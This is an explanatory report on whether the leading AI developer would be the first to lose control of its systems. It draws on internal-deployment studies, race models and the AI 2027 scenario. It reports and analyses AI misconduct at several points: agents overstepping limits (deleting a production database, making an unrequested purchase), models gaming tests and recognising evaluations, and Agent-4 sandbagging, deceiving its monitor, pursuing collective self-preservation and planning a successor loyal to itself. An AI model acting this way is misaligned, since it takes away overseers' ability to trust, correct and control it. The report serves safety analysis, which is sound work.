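# Why the leading AI developer may be the first to lose control of its systems

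## The argument and the terms it uses

A few companies train the world's most capable AI systems. At the end of 2026 the two leaders are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both use systems internally that they have not released to customers. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep such systems from doing serious harm, worry that a developer could lose control of one of its systems, so that people could no longer reliably direct, stop or correct it. A narrower question is which developer would lose control first.

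There is an argument that the first AI developer to lose control of its systems would be the leading one, though one might expect it to be a company that is behind and cutting corners to catch up. The leading developer, or leader, is the one whose best system, released or not, is the most capable at a given time. A follower is a developer whose best system reaches the same capability some months later. The argument has four premises.

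1. Dangerous abilities appear as AI systems pass certain levels of capability, and the leader's systems pass those levels first.
2. The leader uses its systems internally before it releases them, with more access than customers' versions have and often with fewer safeguards.
3. Nobody has tried the leader's methods of alignment and monitoring on systems that capable, and there are no earlier developer's mistakes to learn from.
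4. A system that helps to build its successor can pass a fault on to it.

Alignment is the work of getting a system to pursue the goals its developer intends. A misaligned system pursues goals or takes actions that its developer did not intend. Monitoring means having software or people check what a system does and any readable reasoning it writes out as it works.

People conclude from these premises that the first serious loss of control will happen at the leading company, and that the system will then hold the lead in the company's place, with its computers, research and head start. The second conclusion needs separate support, because a company could lose control of a system, notice and shut it down within days, and still be the leader. For the system to take over the lead, it has to stay out of control long enough to use what the company owns, and the head start has to be so long that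 no rival or government can catch up and intervene.

The opposing view agrees that the leader reaches more capable systems first, but sees this as an advantage. The leader has the most expertise and the best models, which it can use to help check the work of other models. It sees evidence of trouble before anyone else does, and it can use its lead time to work on safety without losing its place. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a related position held by some experts, who think catastrophic loss of control is implausible because monitoring will identify dangerous behaviour and prevent it. Much of the dispute is about whether expertise gained on weaker systems still works on stronger ones.

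### Internal deployment

In April 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer on what companies do with their AI systems before release. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. By this definition, a model that never goes on sale is deployed from the day the company's own staff start working with it.

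AI companies already routinely kept models in-house before release when Stix and colleagues wrote. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and held Voice Engine, a speech model, from late 2022 until early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues expected the gap to widen because AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a system that can do their work may earn a company more if it is used internally than if it is sold. They also noted that a company that sells its best system lets its rivals use it too.

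An internal system can differ from the version customers get in its safeguards, who has access to it, and how it is used. Its safeguards may be weaker, partly because safeguards tend to reduce capability and partly because commercial reasons for caution, such as reputation, apply less to a tool that only staff see. Companies also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Access may be broad (the whole company), narrow (one team, or a few executives), or open to other AI systems. Narrow access lowers the risk of misuse but leaves fewer people who could notice that something is wrong. The company can also use the system in ways no customer does, including to run large parts of its research. In that role, the system may be able to read and change the company's code, start jobs on its computers, and perhaps alter its own training or the software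 that monitors it.

Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this was largely conjecture, because no public evidence existed on what permissions internal systems had. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report drawing on more than two dozen sources, has since found that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some people want the companies to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. That would protect customers but would not reduce the leader's own exposure. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

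The use that matters most for the argument is AI research itself. Stix and colleagues give a rough calculation. They assume that better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, and that an internal system raises this threefold gain in efficiency to ninefold. Since nine is three squared, a normal year's progress then takes half a year. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it triples only the yearly factor and doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold gain a year, and a normal year's progress would take four months. Either way, staff have less time to examine each system before its replacement arrives.

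A fault could also spread this way. The danger the primer describes is scheming, in which a system covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing to behave well. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that gives a system the mission of improving AI research. The system cuts training costs to a third, and the impressed developers grant it more resources and autonomy. Ethics reviews, legal questions and attempts to change its goal then become obstacles, and each time the system quietly gets round one, its success reinforces the habit. It ends up with hidden copies of itself, influence over its successors and, at the extreme, covert control of the company. This scenario is the basis for the conclusion that the system takes over the lead.

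Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers only systems that a company has deployed in AI research, that are highly capable, and that are both misaligned and inclined to scheme. The first condition largely holds, since the companies say publicly that they use AI extensively in their research. Capability is rising fast. The inclination to scheme is harder to confirm or rule out, because a system that schemes well hides it. The stakes rise as staff hand over more decisions to these systems, a process that *Apollo Update May 2026* calls handoff.

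### Methods that nobody has tried at this level

Developers have often been able to argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do much harm. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen's guide to such safety arguments, gives the example of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The evaluation group METR judged it mainly on the length of task it could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. That was about 2 hours 40 minutes, well short of what independent AI research or escape would require. These inability arguments get harder to sustain as models improve, and the leading developer is the first that can no longer rely on them.

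The developer then needs evidence about how the model behaves, and that evidence is becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and that they have become better at finding loopholes that earn a high score without doing the task. Training against this behaviour reduces it but does not eliminate it, and can produce outputs that evade the monitor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model's internal processing reflected the possibility that it was in a test. The share was much higher in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as resisting shutdown.

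A good result on those tests is now weaker evidence of how a model behaves outside them. But the developer itself looked for the problem, measured it and published the figure, as the opposing view predicts a leader would. Nobody can yet show that finding a weakness in a test leads to a better test before the next model arrives.

### Three degrees of loss of control

People use "loss of control" for anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to the end of humanity, so the claim that it happens first at the leading developer means little without a definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They sorted these 12 by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence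 (how hard it is to interrupt), and proposed three degrees of loss of control.

*Deviation* covers events that do some harm and are easy to contain. In one case, a coding system deleted an entire production database although its user had told it to change nothing. In another, Operator, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser), bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The category's upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, a US government threshold for national-level events that the Apollo team adjusted for inflation.

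*Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals, ports and other infrastructure nearly stop working. People eventually take the systems offline while the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios are in this category.

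*Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The standard example is human extinction, which is the outcome in the other four scenarios.

The Apollo team does not count deviation as loss of control, though they allow that some cases may be early warnings of worse. That seems right for this argument too, because deviations are common and happen at companies of every rank, so it matters little which company had the first one. "Serious" loss of control should therefore mean bounded or strict loss of control. The boundaries between these categories are rough. For lack of better data, the team used the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart does not really measure the two separately, and it has no place for an event that did little damage but was nearly impossible to stop. They also point out that loss of control can be gradual. People may not be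 able to say when control was lost until long afterwards, which would make it hard to establish who lost it first.

### Who is the leader?

The leader's best system may be one that outsiders have never used, so the ranking of public models is weak evidence of who leads. In *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174, on 26 November. Even public models are becoming hard to rank, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported from METR's evaluations the same month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

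In the last weeks of 2026, both companies published the pretraining loss of their internal models, a measure of how well a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of its training. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

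*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the figures for OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, including one for an unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is a reply that gives Anthropic's curve. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, identifies three unreleased models on Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November. The November model is well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, in overall capability.

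None of this shows who is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that one can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve problems. Outside inspection has not supplied the missing information. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed regular figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents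 and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to embed outside evaluators in the company.

This uncertainty does little harm to the argument that the leader loses control first, because some company is in front whether or not anyone knows which. It is a bigger problem for the opposing view, because a company can use its lead for safety only if it believes it has one, and two companies that look level from outside may also look level to each other. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models better. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but published them because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. This is a small example of a front-runner giving something up for safety. However, he was asking other developers to adopt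 the same limits, which suggests that a front-runner has little room to slow down alone.

### First exposed and first harmed

A developer is exposed to a danger once it runs a system that has the dangerous ability in a place where the system could use it. Harm occurs when the system uses that ability and damages someone. The leader reaches each level of capability earlier and uses its systems internally first, which makes a good case that it is exposed first. To show that the first harm also comes from its systems, the argument must establish that the leader's methods fail at the new level and that faults pass from one system to the next before staff catch them.

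The first developer to face the danger may not be the first to lose control. The leader may handle the danger, and a follower with less skilled staff may then reach the same capability and suffer the first serious loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues emphasize circumstances a developer chooses, such as where it deploys a system and what tools and permissions the system has. A follower that grants broad permissions to a somewhat weaker system could lose control before a careful leader does. The follower could learn from the leader's near misses only if the leader disclosed them.

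The harm can also fall entirely outside the company. Mills lists the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, among the incidents caused by unreleased models. In that case the developer was exposed to the risk, but an outside company was harmed. There is hardly a question of who suffers first from strict loss of control, because it could begin in a single country but would affect every nation alike. People with no part in building the system therefore have as much at stake as the company that runs it.

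## Race models in which the winner may lose control

How careful a leading developer can be depends partly on how close its rivals are. Several researchers have built small mathematical models in which teams, companies or countries race to build a powerful AI that the winner may lose control of. The models leave out nearly everything about how AI systems work, but they are useful for seeing which assumptions, some of them doubtful, imply that the leader is the most likely to lose control.

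### A lead that pays for safety

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to be very powerful. Each team has a capability c and picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

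A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it sets its safety level s too high, the second team can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To overtake, the second team must set its own safety just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ, the chance that its AI works. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team gets 1 − e when it does, so it expects s(1 − e). The second team does better by overtaking when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest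 level that gives the second team no reason to overtake, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader sets its safety level, s, at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster is zero. This supports the view that the leader is well placed to avoid disaster if its lead is large and its enmity toward its rivals is not too high.

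Two assumptions limit what the model can show about who loses control first. Armstrong and colleagues specify in a footnote that only the winner's safety counts, and a careless team that builds a disastrous AI before anyone else has by definition won. In the 60% example, the second team has to settle at a safety level of 0.2, half the leader's, because if it were any more careful, the leader could be more careful too and still win. The second team's greater recklessness causes no harm because the race ends when the leader finishes. The model is therefore not evidence that leaders lose control before followers do, because it assumes that the disaster happens to the winner.

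They also assumed that a team can choose its level of safety and knows what level it has reached. A leader with a lead of 0.5 reaches s = 1 just by choosing to. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that nobody has tried the leader's methods on systems as capable as its own. A leader could use its whole lead on precautions that do not work and believe that s = 1 when s is far lower.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities that each fall at random between 0 and 0.5. The formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if each knows both. With five fully informed teams, the chance is 83%. Complete ignorance is always safest, but AI companies know at least something about their own systems,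 so the relevant comparison for them is between private and public knowledge. Public knowledge can lower or raise the risk. It lowers the risk in the two-team example above, but with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, it raises two teams' chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. The model therefore does not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic made the race safer by publishing their loss curves.

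There is some behavioural evidence for the temptation to undercut. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could develop safely or unsafely. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. People in a laboratory game are not company executives, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is in the industry, but the effect is in the direction that Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

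### A leader that can pause

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change course at any time. The paper followed a call in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for developers to slow down until safety research catches up. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit would ever do this without government intervention.

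Each firm picks a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed and which neither firm can increase. Once the more capable firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This risk never falls as the firm moves further ahead of safety research. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. The changing risk can be summarized by one number, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing equally profitable.

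The outcome depends on where that number falls:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and permanent restraint by both cannot last.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint can last, and racing whatever happens is no longer a stable strategy for both firms.
- In between, either outcome is stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. The leader is exactly at the limit of what safety research can handle and has a small lead. If the follower never slows down, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the follower catches up, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to make a leader race when it does not trust its rival to stop.

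In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. If the leader is slightly beyond the safe level, waiting can be worthwhile. If it is far beyond, it races on forever, because a pause would not switch off the systems it already has. The risk would continue while safety research slowly caught up, and the leader would give up growth in the meantime. This counts against the view that a leader will use its lead for safety when trouble appears, since a profit-maximising leader has the least reason to stop when its systems are furthest beyond what anyone can control.

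Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their best model for a fixed period before deploying it. In the middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if that period is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm race in secret and build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. The conclusion about information is nearly the opposite of the one from 2013, because teams in the 2013 model use information to judge how little safety they can get away with, while firms here use it to catch each other cheating.

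This part of the work assumes that capabilities produce profit and risk only after deployment, so a firm racing in secret runs no risk from a hidden AI system until it releases it. However, an unreleased system was behind the Hugging Face breach. Firms that recognised this danger would find secret racing less attractive; otherwise, secret racing would be more dangerous than the race model assumes.

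### How fast a decisive lead has to come

The models described so far end with a disaster. The second conclusion from the opening argument, that a misaligned system takes over the lead, also depends on what the lead is worth. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term decisive strategic advantage. According to Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, the term means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. The holder can be a state, a company or an AI system.

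*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), summarises Bostrom's argument that the first project to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could gain permanent control, along with objections to it. The project would get there quickly while its rivals were still at a lower level, and could then disable their projects. An AI would be better placed to do this than a human organisation. Its parts share one goal, so it has no disloyal employees to leak its methods, and it lacks much of the confusion and poor coordination that hold people back. Even a rival that watched closely would need time to switch to the better approach. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is a detailed story of this kind about a leading company.

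Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the idea against racing. They start from claims like the one in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. They accept this for the sake of argument and ask what would have to be true:

1. An advantage is relative. If AI improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up. They could also see a decisive lead coming, and use espionage or force to stop it.
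2. A decisive advantage therefore needs a very rapid leap. The new system has to beat every existing military and every other advanced AI, including any likely coalition of them.
3. That kind of speed probably means that AI is doing the research that improves AI. Methods of control that work on one generation may then fail on a much more capable one, and there is little time to invent new ones.
4. A system that can defeat the armies of great powers is also the worst system to lose control of.

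A developer that races for a decisive advantage is racing toward the conditions in which control is hardest to keep. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general. They argue only that it is more likely and more harmful if, as their opponents assume, advanced AI would give its developer a decisive advantage.

I think the second step usually holds, but not always. In a footnote they allow that a front-runner could pull away through gradual progress, but they consider this less likely because rivals would see it coming and the benefits would spread across borders. The argument is also about states, whereas a rival company cannot bomb a data centre and may not know how far behind it is. A company might therefore pull away from other companies at a speed that would not be enough to pull away from the Chinese or American government. But it would not have a decisive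 strategic advantage, because those governments would still be there.

A different objection to the third step is that AI systems might speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. Aschenbrenner's case for racing relies on a similar idea. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by putting extra work into alignment at the critical time. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that he assumed China would not attack first and the American government would care about safety, in which it has so far shown little interest. That is a good reply to the political half of his plan, but it does not settle whether safety research can keep pace. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that faster safety research would make restraint easier to sustain but would not be enough by itself. When risk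 grows in proportion to how far firms go beyond the safe level, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

Katzke and Futerman's argument matters for the leading developer because it connects the two conclusions from the opening. A misaligned system inherits a decisive lead only if progress is fast, and fast progress also makes the company more likely to lose control. If progress is gradual, the company has more time to notice the misalignment, and the lead is worth less to a system that escapes with it. Because both the chance of a decisive lead and the chance of losing control depend on the speed of progress, estimating them separately and multiplying them would be a mistake.

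### Reasons to doubt that anyone pulls ahead

Many people doubt that a front-runner would gain a decisive advantage. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) sets out their case before disputing it. They argue that sudden jumps in technology are rare and that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They expect progress to look more like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects trading and stealing each other's ideas and coalitions forming against whoever is in front.

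In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading group's post on Bostrom's chapter, participants considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. The same participant agreed that a very fast change could still produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most people by surprise, but saw little reason to expect such an advantage otherwise. Grace added that until a project overtakes everyone else, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving about as fast.

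Mateusz doubts that the United States could build a decisive AI soon enough to matter, even if one is possible in principle. Being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it didn't get the political outcome it wanted in any of them. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. They also cite other writers who think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

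Doubts about whether an AI lead would be decisive weaken a state's hopes of domination more than they weaken the case that AI is dangerous. A state wants to impose its values without unacceptable losses, but a misaligned system may not care about losses. Mateusz similarly argues that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation without being able to reliably shift the world order in one country's favour. A system that destroyed itself while wrecking the world would never have had a decisive strategic advantage. So the leading company could suffer a catastrophic loss of control even if its lead was not decisive.

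### When the follower is the one that gambles

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a well-informed leader could choose to risk losing control. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. But if it thought human extinction was more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance, and expected China to keep control of its system, it would hold back.

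Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make that judgement the key variable. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both states suffer harm C, which can be greater than 1. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's effective capability. The variable σ represents uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins.

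*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that in the standard theory of risky investment, the value of waiting rises with the cost of a mistake, but a misaligned system harms the winner and the loser alike. A country that stays out of the race still suffers the damage, so it has less reason to stay out.

Roussel and colleagues derive the cost of losing control at which each state prefers to pause. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas give these thresholds:

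| Frontrunner's lead | State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | C of 1.6 or more | C of 8.9 or more |
| 0.2 | Frontrunner | Always | C of 1.4 or more |
| 0.2 | Laggard | C of 3.6 or more | C of 16.4 or more |

When C = 2, both states think losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If neither is ahead, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would race whatever the other did. If the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, it pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion. The laggard then wins about 38% of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe is a little under 6%, all of it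 from the laggard's system, compared with 15% if both raced.

This is the clearest case in the models of a follower losing control while the leader does not. It depends on the lead being large enough for the frontrunner to feel safe and small enough for the laggard to have a chance. It also assumes that a state can pause and still win with no risk, so here too a careful leader can be perfectly safe. Roussel and colleagues list other limits of their model. States choose only once, and the race ends with the first superintelligence, although a loser might go on to build its own. States also act on the cost they perceive, so a leader that underestimates the danger will race in a situation where an informed leader would pause.

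### What an escaped system would inherit

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) extend the argument to what happens after someone loses control, though they offer no new model. They list three dangers of a race between the United States and China: a rival could overtake, the race could provoke a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. They expect a state with a decisive advantage to replace the present disorder among states with a hierarchy, and write that an escaped superintelligence "might itself become the hierarch".

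Some evidence suggests that the current leader may not be the first to lose control. Developing AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so the most careless project may be the first to reach a dangerous level. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If many projects can reach a dangerous level, the outcome for everyone depends on the least cautious one. A careless follower could then overtake the leader just before losing control. The first loss of control would still happen at the leading project, but only because that project had just taken the lead.

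They also repeat a suggestion that an escaped system might send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, promising to help them dominate the world. Other countries would then catch up faster, so the system would gain only part of the company's lead.

### How much a head start matters

None of these models gives the probability that the leader loses control first when both the leader and the follower are at risk. The calculation below is this report's own illustration and uses invented risk figures.

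Suppose the leader reaches a dangerous level of capability and from then on has a constant monthly risk h1 of losing control. A follower reaches the same level L months later and has a monthly risk h2. For the first L months only the leader can lose control, and it gets through them with probability exp(−h1·L), where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. After that either can lose control, and the chance that the follower does so first is h2/(h1 + h2). The chance that the leader's loss comes first is therefore

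1 − exp(−h1·L) · h2/(h1 + h2).

| Leader's monthly risk | Follower's monthly risk | Leader first, 6-month lead | Leader first, 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 61% | 69% |
| 1% | 4% | 25% | 29% |
| 4% | 1% | 84% | 88% |

If both developers face the same monthly risk, the leader's head start makes it more likely to lose control first, but not by a wide margin. Doubling the lead from six months to a year changes the odds less than cutting the leader's risk does. With a six-month lead and a follower whose monthly risk is 4%, the odds are even when the leader's monthly risk is about 2.8%. The first row fits the case where staff and tools make no difference to risk, the second fits a leader whose expertise lowers its risk, and the third fits a follower that learns from the leader's mistakes.

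The formula assumes that somebody eventually loses control and that each developer's risk stays the same from month to month, though in reality it would change with every new model. The formula also includes only one follower. With three followers, each at 4% a month and six months behind, the chance that the leader is first to lose control falls from 61% to 41%. The leader is still about twice as likely to be first as any one follower, but the first loss is more likely to happen at one of the followers than at the leader.

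The leader's chance of losing control first is also a poor measure of the overall danger. Rendall and colleagues argue that every state has an interest in sharing solutions to alignment, since none gains when a rival loses control. Suppose the leader has a six-month lead and shares methods that cut a single follower's monthly risk from 4% to 1%, while its own stays at 4%. The chance that the leader loses control first rises from 61% to 84%, even though the combined monthly risk, once the follower also faces it, falls from 8% to 5%.

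## AI 2027 and the leading company's misaligned system

The race models leave out almost everything that happens inside the companies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of what could happen there, and it is more detailed than any other account of a leading developer losing control. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster. The team started from the state of AI in early 2025, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and threw out several drafts. The first version they finished ends with AI systems killing nearly everyone. They then wrote a more hopeful ending that branches off from the same events, so the two endings should not be read as equally likely in their view.

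AI 2027 calls its fictional leading company OpenBrain and puts its rivals three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's main foreign rival is DeepCent, which absorbs China's best researchers after the government nationalises AI research in 2026.

### What OpenBrain's agents do

In AI 2027, OpenBrain concentrates on systems that are good at AI research, because each one helps to build the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the benefit with a multiplier on algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which they take to account for about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power.

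| System | In use inside OpenBrain | Multiplier | Alignment, as the authors imagine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5, later 2 | Often tells researchers what they want to hear |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, rising to 10 by June | Misaligned, but not working against the company |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 | Working against the company |

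Agent-1 writes code under close supervision, and OpenBrain sells it to the public. With Agent-2, every researcher manages a team of AI agents. The safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret, and only about 250 staff and officials know what it can do. Chinese spies also know, and in February 2027 they steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

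In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which is a better coder than any person. Agent-3 no longer reasons in written English, and instead passes strings of internal numbers back to itself. AI 2027 calls these strings neuralese, and staff cannot read them. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so Agent-2 does much of the checking. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release to outsiders, so the institute sees nothing. By June most of the human researchers have nothing useful to add.

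In AI 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. Its 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed and also handle the company's cybersecurity. Agent-3, which is much less capable, monitors them.

### How Agent-4 comes to be misaligned

OpenBrain trains each of its systems on the Spec, a document that lists the goals and rules it wants them to follow. Staff can watch how a system behaves, but they cannot check whether it has adopted the Spec or only learned to look as if it had.

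OpenBrain first trains Agent-3 to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. It then trains Agent-3 on long, difficult tasks and rewards success, which gradually weakens those traits. A system that scores better by being slightly misleading learns a looser meaning of "honest". Subgoals that help with almost any task, such as gathering resources or impressing people, become goals in themselves. Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up failures, and early in its training it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer as training goes on, but OpenBrain cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

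In AI 2027, Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and gets far more of the same training. Agent-3 helps grade it but cannot follow its reasoning, and outside easily checked subjects, Agent-3 cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 ends up with drives to succeed at tasks, push AI research forward, and gain knowledge and influence. It regards the Spec much as a company regards regulations that get in its way. A single copy does not mind being shut down, which happens constantly in ordinary research, but the copies as a group act to preserve themselves and expand.

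Agent-4 does not try to escape, because it will get to design its successor, Agent-5, if OpenBrain continues to trust it. It intends to make Agent-5 loyal to itself instead of the Spec. This matches the fourth premise of the opening argument, except that Agent-4 passes on its fault deliberately. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their account of Agent-4's motives as speculative. They also think it quite plausible that such a system would care about people to some extent, which would make the story much less bleak.

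### The evidence and a two-month lead

Agent-3 notices that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when it adds random noise to them. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been doing badly on purpose. OpenBrain's probes, which detect particular kinds of thought in a network's internal activity, also pick up thoughts of deception and AI takeover while Agent-4 is doing unrelated work. The alignment team has deliberately built misaligned models and found that OpenBrain's training would neither remove such misalignment nor reliably reveal it.

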